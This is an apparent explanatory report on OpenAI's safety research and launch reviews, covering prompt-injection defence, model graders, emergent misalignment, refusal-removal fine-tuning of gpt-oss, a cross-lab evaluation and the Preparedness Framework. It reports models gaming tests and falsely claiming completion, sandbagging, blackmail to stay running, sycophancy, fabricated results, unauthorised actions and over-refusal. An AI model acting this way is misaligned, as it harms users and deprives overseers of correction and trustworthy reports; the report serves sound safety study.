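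To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which used safe-completions. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. An automatic grader sorted the requests by apparent intent and scored the answers.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completions made answers to dual-use requests safer and kept safety about the same on plainly harmless or malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal acts, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious. GPT-5 had a larger safety advantage over o3, of 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also a more capable model with different training data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to safe-completions.

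The automatic measure of helpfulness favors the new method because it gives any bare refusal the lowest mark, 1 out of 4, and gives a higher mark to a refusal with useful advice. The controlled model's gain of more than one point on malicious requests therefore partly reflects how OpenAI defined helpfulness. The human evaluation is better evidence because OpenAI showed outside reviewers pairs of answers to 2,000 requests and didn't give them its safety policy.

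| Model | Share of answers judged safe | Share of comparisons in which it was judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled model, safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The reviewers found safe-completions clearly more helpful and slightly safer. They gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers from the controlled model, and to half as many answers from GPT-5 as from o3.

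Safe-completions also seem to have made the remaining mistakes less serious. OpenAI tested the models on 620 requests about biological risk, including some that only sounded dangerous. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. This drop in severity matters more than a small change in the number of unsafe answers, because a vague paragraph about a pathogen is much less dangerous than a working procedure.

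### The instruction hierarchy

Heidecke also co-wrote *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. He and his colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text from websites or other tools. For instance, an email assistant should ignore a message that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The training improved defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions by 63% and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the model sometimes refused harmless requests.

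OpenAI published a successor, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), on 10 March 2026, without Heidecke as an author. It separates OpenAI's own instructions from those of outside developers, which gives four levels. Training GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept inventing new attacks raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its success rate against human attackers who adapted their methods rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, though users' preference scores fell slightly. Outside OpenAI, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels.

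### Models as graders

Rule-based rewards, deliberative alignment and safe-completions all depend on language models to score other models' answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, objects that the model in effect judges its own work during training, with no human involved. If the grader starts with a mistake, training will strengthen it. For example, a grader that treated every mention of bleach as a request for a weapon would train the model to refuse questions about cleaning with bleach, and would then score those refusals as correct.

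OpenAI can reply that people still check the results. Mu and colleagues compared their grader with labels they made by hand, and the reviewers of safe-completions broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Such checks would catch a model that was wrong about bleach. Mowshowitz accepts this but doubts that human checks would catch much that older methods miss. If a model gave good answers only because it had worked out what the grader rewarded, its answers would still look good to a person.

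This worry has become more serious since 2024. OpenAI has written on its alignment research blog about "reward-seeking", in which a model works out what its grader rewards and changes its behaviour to match. Versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly about their graders during training without special prompting. OpenAI's examples include evaluations of GPT-5.6, which it launched the week Heidecke announced his departure.

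Guo and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that model graders are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. They therefore score each answer with a short computer program, which is much harder to fool. The program can check, for example, whether the answer contains a secret password.

Programs can only check simple things, however. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training data because no program could grade them objectively. A program could check whether an answer mentions ammonia, but it couldn't tell a safety warning from a recipe. So OpenAI still needs model graders for the judgments that matter most in handling dual-use requests, and the best it can do is keep testing them against human judgments.

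### Tests by the developer

OpenAI chose most of the tests on which its methods did well. For part of their evaluation, Mu and colleagues used the same propositions as in training, though on different requests, and their human judges were members of the team. Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's policies and automatic graders. A company can mislead itself this way without being dishonest, because a mistake in its idea of a good answer will affect both the training and the test.

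OpenAI's papers include some protection against bias. In the study of rule-based rewards, the judges didn't know which model they were marking, and OpenAI released code and data. In the safe-completions study, the outside reviewers used their own ideas of safety. Real requests from ChatGPT are better test material than most outsiders could obtain. The human evaluation of safe-completions therefore deserves more weight than the automatic scores, even though OpenAI organised it.

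Deliberative alignment did well on public tests, but Mowshowitz pointed out that they used jailbreaks designed to defeat models without this kind of reasoning. Attackers would probably adapt. He still thought the method worked well for what he called "mundane safety", meaning the everyday task of stopping a model from helping with things it shouldn't, but he had doubts about relying on it to control much more capable systems.

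Outsiders can't repeat the experiments OpenAI ran on its own models, because the company doesn't release those models or the full training data. They can try the training method on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Such tests give independent evidence about the method, but a poor result may be due to a weaker model or a less careful replication.

### Whether models only recite the rules

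BlueDot Impact raises the concern that, in deliberative alignment, a model's chain of thought can be a justification added after the fact. If so, training on good examples of reasoning might teach the model to write convincing paragraphs about safety policy that have little influence on its answer.

The best independent evidence on this comes from a University of Maryland paper, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had open reasoning models write examples of safety reasoning, then trained six other models on them. The trained models learned to reason this way but still gave some unsafe answers. Many of those answers contained safety reasoning and then gave harmful help anyway.

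They also had each model answer every harmful request eight times. In many cases where a single answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the model's behaviour depended partly on chance. In the model's internal calculations, the unsafe answers tended to resemble what it would have produced before safety training, which suggests that the training had added a new behaviour without fully removing the old one.

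Pathmanathan and Huang used this resemblance to choose safer answers, selecting from each group of eight the one least like the original model. This cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of jailbreaks, but scores also fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a test of general knowledge. Their models were much smaller than o1, and most were trained on reasoning from a different model, whereas OpenAI trains a model on examples produced by the same kind of model. The study therefore shows that deliberative alignment can leave unsafe behaviour in place, but it does not establish how much remains in OpenAI's models.

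There is also evidence that teaching models to reason about safety is the right approach. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) changed parts of models' internal processing to see what caused refusals. They concluded that models with conventional safety training often refuse harmful requests without really understanding why they are harmful, which makes disguised requests more likely to succeed. They recommend training with explicit reasoning. If they are right, deliberative alignment only partly fixes a weakness that is worse in older methods.

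OpenAI tried the method on a different problem in 2025. Working with Apollo Research, it trained o3 and a smaller model to reason about rules against "covert actions", which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The Decoder reported that the rate of such actions in o3 fell from about 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may disappear when a model does not think it is being tested.

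Even a model that sincerely applied its rules could behave badly if the rules were flawed. Mowshowitz fears that OpenAI will come to equate good behaviour with avoiding technical violations of a written text. He compares the method to telling a person to slow down and consult the manual, which helps only if the person has the right aims and the manual promotes them. The deliberative alignment paper partly answers this concern. It says that OpenAI expects its policies to change, and that learning to make models follow today's rules precisely is practice for a time when mistakes would do far more harm. The paper also concedes that a more capable model might reject human constraints altogether. Deliberative alignment was a method for getting a cooperative model to apply a policy well, and the paper does not show that it would work on a model with its own aims.

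### What later models use

OpenAI has mostly combined these methods rather than replacing them. GPT-5 uses safe-completions, which keep the first stage of deliberative alignment and change only the kinds of response the model learns. Yuan and colleagues treat rule-based rewards as earlier work, and their formula multiplies two overall scores, whereas the older one added up many small ones. But they kept the central idea that a model can grade answers against a written policy. The papers don't show whether OpenAI kept the same training method for the models it released in 2026.

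Researchers elsewhere have taken up the idea that a refusal should give a reason and offer something useful. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) trained five open models to reason about principles. On principles absent from their training, the share of blunt refusals fell from 58.5% to 34.2%, and the share of refusals that offered an alternative rose from 35.2% to 65.0%. These figures measure how the models refused, so they can't show whether the stated principles actually caused the refusals.

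Researchers agree less about giving a partial answer where a model would once have refused. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adopts the explanations and alternatives but keeps the existing line between requests to answer and requests to refuse. This offers less help than safe-completions can, but with a lower risk of revealing too much. OpenAI's approach seems better for the cleaning question, since a partial answer could prevent an accident and adds almost nothing to what is on the bottle. The case for a firm refusal is stronger in subjects such as virology, where even a general answer might help someone do harm.

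## Experiments on harmful behaviour in models, including tests by another laboratory

Safety training works only if a model applies what it learned from a limited set of examples to new requests. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied how the effects of bad examples can spread in the same way. A model trained to give wrong answers on one subject could become malicious on many others.

Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, known as emergent misalignment, earlier in the year. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated when and why this happens, and how to undo it, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

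Heidecke is seventh among the paper's nine authors. Six of the others were core contributors and he was not, so he had some part in the work but did not lead it. Tejal Patwardhan, who had managed the Preparedness team day to day, is also an author.

### Training on bad advice

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then had it write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and did the same with secure and insecure code.

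The researchers then asked the copies 44 test questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A grader, also based on GPT-4o, checked the answers for malicious intent to harm or control people and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. The researchers read a sample of the answers with high misalignment scores and confirmed that most of the scores were justified.

Models trained on wrong answers became misaligned in every field tested, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader treated as incoherent. The result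 is still worrying because a company is most likely to miss subtle errors when it checks its training data.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much as the normal one. The team also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. o3-mini also became misaligned, but the version without safety training became substantially worse than the normal one.

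A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspected that the model already contained something like a bad character, which the training only had to bring out. The chains of thought fit this idea. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the misaligned versions sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

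### The features behind the behaviour

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out what the bad training had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of numbers, called a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature in a given text. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one text, so a researcher can collect the passages where a feature is strong and work out what they have in common.

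The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The researchers compared the average strength of each one on the 44 questions before and after the bad training, and selected 1,000 that had risen. They then tested whether these features affected the model's behaviour by adding them to its activations, or subtracting them, as it wrote:

new activations = old activations + c × d

A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c weakens it. The researchers kept the ten features with the strongest effect. Strengthening one of them made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. This is better evidence that the feature causes misalignment than the rise in its strength alone, which could have been a side effect.

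Wang and colleagues named the most powerful feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters, and it is also strong in role-playing jailbreaks. Several other features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

According to the researchers, a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, some of them immoral. Training on bad car advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because strengthening that character makes the wrong answers more likely. The same character would also recommend robbing a bank, so the model's behaviour gets worse on other subjects too.

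### Reversing the effect

Further training on a small amount of good data reversed most of the misalignment. The researchers took the copy trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

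In a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The copy retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the copy retrained on secure code. Good data from another field seems to have removed most of the general bad behaviour but less of the tendency to write insecure code.

The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. When the researchers mixed right and wrong answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already noticeably stronger at 5%, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. A developer who monitored it might catch a problem that ordinary tests missed. But Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out. They acknowledge that finding an unknown fault would be harder.

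The effect was also weaker or different when the training was more like a company's normal work:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice in one field | Broad misalignment |
| Rewards for wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
| Cheating on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Ordinary data written by people | Broad misalignment only if the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned |

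The coding result is the most relevant to OpenAI, because models learn to cheat on such tasks during normal training. The cheating model had become more deceptive but scored zero for misalignment on the main test, so a company that relied on that test alone would have passed the model.

### Follow-up studies of personas

Independent researchers have since supported the main finding. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening such features returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn harmful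 personas from their training text.

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing a model after harmful training with the original, so the features might only describe the effects of that training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this possible objection by identifying the relevant directions in a model before any harmful training and comparing their effects with those of random directions. It concludes that the persona exists before harmful training, which then makes use of it.

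It is less clear whether a model keeps all its characters and simply favours a worse one, or loses some of its ability to keep them distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while preserving the differences between its characters, then checking whether it still becomes misaligned. If it does not, the loss of distinct characters would be a more likely cause of misalignment than Wang and colleagues' account implies.

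### The worst case for an open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss to the public. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to behave badly, and OpenAI cannot revoke their access as it can by closing a ChatGPT account. Testing how often the released model refuses dangerous requests therefore reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it.

Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the worst-case risks by acting as attackers themselves (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Two of the five had also worked on the persona study. Heidecke was not an author and is not named in the paper's long acknowledgements, so the credit belongs to OpenAI as a whole.

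The researchers imagined a skilled group that had a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing requests, then to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. Refusals fell to almost zero with no loss of general ability, so gpt-oss's safety training offers little protection against anyone able to retrain the model.

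Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below the High threshold for severe risk. They also compared it with the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. If attackers could already download something nearly as capable, releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It generally did better than the Chinese models, though often not by much, but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. The finding that gpt-oss remained below o3 in biology therefore depends on OpenAI's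 own tests.

The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. A small improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. The models date from mid-2025, so their failures are a poor guide to what later models can do.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available but did not significantly advance it. They wrote that this finding contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI also had to consider the likely threats and the available safeguards.

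The study's most important weakness is that the researchers may not have reached the worst case. They concede that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that another kind of training might have produced higher scores. Like the results of OpenAI's launch tests, the scores are therefore minimum estimates of capability.

The researchers did not give the Chinese models the malicious training they gave gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous. This bias strengthens OpenAI's case for release. For hacking, however, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not measure what it added beyond existing open models.

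Comparing each new open model with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each model were three points more capable than the last, ten releases would add 30 points without any one of them seeming like a large step. Wallace and colleagues raise this danger and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold if progress continued. Their study is a reasonable argument for releasing gpt-oss, but OpenAI would need a new study for a more capable model.

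Leaving dangerous material out of a model's initial training should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse. OpenAI had cut several biology-related training datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Yet with the same later training, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model without that cut. This makes future releases harder to defend, because OpenAI would probably have to remove much more data, or choose better what to remove, for filtering to work as a safeguard.

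### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, then published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own tests and relaxed some of the usual safeguards on its own models.

OpenAI published its report under the company's name and did not identify the team that took part (OpenAI, 2025). Its tests of jailbreaks and conflicting instructions resemble the work of Safety Systems, so some of Heidecke's staff were probably involved. This is a guess, and the credit belongs to OpenAI as a whole.

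The companies had reasons to distrust each other. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that August over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The exchange is useful evidence because a rival has less reason than a model's developer to overlook faults, although it also has reasons to exaggerate them.

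Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and its staff built more detailed scenarios by hand. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, one agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time.

The worst results for OpenAI concerned misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more likely than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Often a direct request was enough. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quotes Anthropic as calling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "more permissive than we would expect". The models were available to the public, but with safeguards that Anthropic's testers did not face.

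o3 did much better. It resisted misuse about as well as Sonnet 4, and Anthropic judged it better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. Its training in deliberative alignment may have helped, but reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because o4-mini was also a reasoning model and did badly.

Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model. In the most serious cases, a model at first challenged a user's paranoid or delusional beliefs, then gradually came to support them. This happened most often with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering version of GPT-4o that April, and Anthropic's results suggested that the problem extended beyond that update.

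o3's caution had a cost. It refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* also reported that it refused some relatively harmless requests. OpenAI, on the other hand, found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. These were a different kind of refusal. Claude was declining to state facts it was unsure of, while o3 was declining to help with something that might be harmful.

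All the models tried blackmail in some artificial scenarios where this would keep them in operation. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it was "not acutely concerned" about the worst forms of misalignment in any of them. It was more worried about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, and those models may have given higher scores to answers like their own. Most of its tests also used a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations for its models, which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. The good results for o3 are therefore more convincing than the bad ones for o4-mini.

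### OpenAI's response

OpenAI largely accepted the findings. It said the weaknesses Anthropic had identified generally matched its own research priorities, and it praised some of Anthropic's less conventional tests. It also reported that GPT-5, which it had launched in early August, was substantially better at resisting misuse, avoiding sycophancy and getting facts right. It credited safe-completions with part of the improvement on misuse.

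Anthropic had not tested GPT-5, so this reply relied on OpenAI's own results. Lawfare noted that the exercise covered only models already available to the public. Its results could inform people using those models but could not help either company decide whether to launch its next one. In 2026 Anthropic included GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in new simulations of harmful compliance and of models acting against a user's instructions.

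The two companies also got different results for o4-mini, which was among the most resistant models in OpenAI's jailbreak tests but readily helped with misuse in Anthropic's conversations. OpenAI had taken 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it. Anthropic often gave the model permissive instructions from the start and let a simulated user talk to it at length. The model may have learned to recognise tricks without learning to refuse a dangerous request made plainly in a setting that seemed to allow it.

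### Tests that models recognise

Some of the models identified scenarios as possible tests. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 had to write a program that sorted a million numbers in under a millisecond. It concluded this was impossible, planned to change the tests so that its program would pass, and claimed to have finished. In another, it had to check a password at an impossible speed. This time its chain of thought described the task as "likely a honeypot", meaning a trap, and concluded that o3 should report the problem and not cheat.

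Two examples cannot prove that suspicion made the difference, though it did reduce covert actions in OpenAI's work with Apollo Research.

A model may also hide what it can do. In another scenario, o3 learned that a high score could lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge, and it planned to answer some questions wrongly. A model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities could look safer than it was. The gpt-oss study is partly protected against this because its training rewarded the model for succeeding, but most safety tests don't include such training.

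Automatic graders also make mistakes. On OpenAI's disguised questions, Claude appeared slightly less resistant than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord wanted a respectable excuse for turning away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria to apply equally to every applicant, and the grader marked this as a failure.

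OpenAI ran each of its 13 scheming scenarios 100 times. It had designed almost all of them to make its own smaller reasoning models misbehave, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. According to a news report held by the AI Incident Database, Anthropic likewise said that many of the forms of misuse it studied might not be possible in practice. In the same report, Ardi Janjeva of Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security called the examples "a concern" but saw no "critical mass of high-profile real-world cases" yet.

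Controlled tests are much better than records of ordinary use for finding causes. Wang and colleagues could attribute their models' malicious behaviour to training on wrong advice because copies trained on correct answers to the same questions stayed harmless. Nobody could establish this from ChatGPT's conversations with the public, because the users, their questions and the model all keep changing. But a short test can miss harm that ordinary use would reveal. In Anthropic's long test conversations, some models objected to users' delusions at first and agreed with them only later, so they would have passed a test that ended with the first answer.

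## Safety reviews before launch and what the published reports said

When experiments found a fault in a model, OpenAI had to decide whether it should delay the launch. For the most serious risks, it made that decision under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It then published results in system cards, and David Robinson led that work.

### The risks that OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tracks three risks: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It chose them using five criteria. The route to harm must be plausible, OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved, and the harm must be severe, out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

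Each risk has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Risk | High | What High requires | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training real help in making a known threat | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
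| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
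| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Strong security | Fully automates AI research |

Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. As of April 2025, it had not specified them, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level.

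To show that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, OpenAI can argue that a model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would stop an attacker in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, the company can argue that the model can't act alone, that the model reliably follows human values or instructions, or that its overseers would catch misaligned behavior.

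OpenAI also studies five dangers for which it has set no thresholds: models that can work alone for long periods, hide their abilities during tests, copy themselves and resist shutdown, undermine their safeguards, or help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Most misalignment therefore falls outside the tracked risks. A model that lied to its users or deleted their files would not reach High for that reason alone, which became important when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6.

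### What changed in 2025 and what critics disliked

The previous framework also covered persuasion. OpenAI removed it, saying that many of the dangers of persuasion need a society-wide response and don't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It said it would address them through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk.

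Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced by OpenAI's argument about persuasion. He pointed out that the old Critical threshold described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He also put the argument to o3, whose reply called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended at least studying persuasion further. OpenAI's reasoning works for political advertising, but it is weak for a model that met the old threshold, because such a model could plausibly do harm on a very large scale. OpenAI could have put persuasion among the dangers it studies without thresholds, as it did with nuclear weapons.

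The new version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less.

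Particle.news's *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* reported the clause alongside warnings from former employees and other critics. The clause's conditions make it better than a simple right to match a rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met. They also allow standards to fall gradually. If two companies each had such a clause, a lapse by a third could lead both to lower their standards to just above its level. Even without the clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' releases when judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

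*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon afterwards, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it is too vague about how sure OpenAI must be. It also objects that only the cybersecurity threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is a serious gap because a model that speeds up AI research is likely to do a lot of work inside OpenAI, with access to its code, yet a High rating for self-improvement requires only better security.

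OpenAI seems to have kept the April 2025 version of its framework until Heidecke left. Its report on GPT-5.6, dated 9 July 2026, still links to that version.

### The dispute over testing time

Four days before OpenAI published the new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the work, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, but testers had only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reprinted the comments of one tester, who called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

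OpenAI had promised to give models extra training on dangerous subjects to find out how much an attacker could get from them, but the testers complained that it had done this only with older, less capable models. They also complained that it sometimes tested a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model still in development, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

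Heidecke told the newspaper that OpenAI had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", according to JikGuard's copy of a ZDNET article, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*. OpenAI added that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said no rule required the extra training and that it openly documented its methods.

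Automation is a good answer to part of the criticism. A program can test a model with thousands of questions in a few hours, and the new framework relied on such tests because OpenAI was releasing models more often. But automation can't shorten a laboratory study with human volunteers or give an expert more time to think of an attack nobody has tried. Heidecke's reply gave no figures on time or staff, so it didn't refute the report that both had fallen.

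The framework partly settled the question of extra training. OpenAI would match its tests to the access attackers were likely to have, and it gave models with public weights as an example of when to use such training. It did so when testing gpt-oss that summer. For closed models, it would generally test a version that almost never refused.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month without a system card, and critics complained that the company was becoming less open about safety. Heidecke defended the decision on X in May, when the company added the model to ChatGPT. He argued that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, so it did not raise the same safety questions as a frontier model.

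This fits the framework, because OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments" and decides for itself what counts as one. A model less capable than o3 probably couldn't help a novice build a weapon if o3 couldn't, but it can still be more likely to act harmfully, as Anthropic's tests of GPT-4.1 and o3 showed that summer. Companies building products on GPT-4.1 might have learned of this risk from a system card with ordinary safety tests.

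### The ratings from o3-mini to GPT-5.6

No OpenAI model had reached a High rating by April 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI gave even its cheapest new model that rating for both biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | Date of card | Biology | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement | Main misalignment finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and o3 | January and April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High | o3 sometimes invented results when a tool failed |
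| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | High (first) | Below High | Below High | Presented the output of its own scripts as results from a biology tool |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex | August to December 2025 | High | Below High | Below High | GPT-5.1 used its web tool as a calculator while appearing to search |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | High | High (first) | Below High | Codex models tended to destroy users' edits, so OpenAI trained this one not to |
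| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | High | High | Below High | Tried to cheat in 15% of a British government institute's cybersecurity tests |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | High | High | Below High | Took more unauthorised actions that users would strongly object to |

The ratings for GPT-5.5 are the ones OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster version. Before April 2025, OpenAI also used low and medium ratings and counted self-improvement as part of a wider risk called model autonomy. The misalignment findings come from different tests, some run by outsiders, so they don't show a steady trend.

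OpenAI gave both first High ratings as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. With GPT-5, it again said that it had no definitive evidence of a danger from novices. This caution makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a High rating can mean either that a model is dangerous or that OpenAI's tests are no longer hard enough to show that it isn't.

### Heidecke's warning about biological weapons

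OpenAI warned the public a month before its first High rating. On 18 June 2025, Heidecke told Axios that he expected some of o3's successors to reach that level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). "We are more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with," he said, rather than predicting that the models would invent new diseases. OpenAI calls the danger of such replication "novice uplift" because the model would help people without an expert's training.

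Heidecke said it would not be enough for the safeguards to stop 99% of dangerous requests, or even to fail only once in 100,000. "We basically need, like, near perfection," he said, adding that human monitors would have to catch whatever the automatic systems missed before it caused harm.

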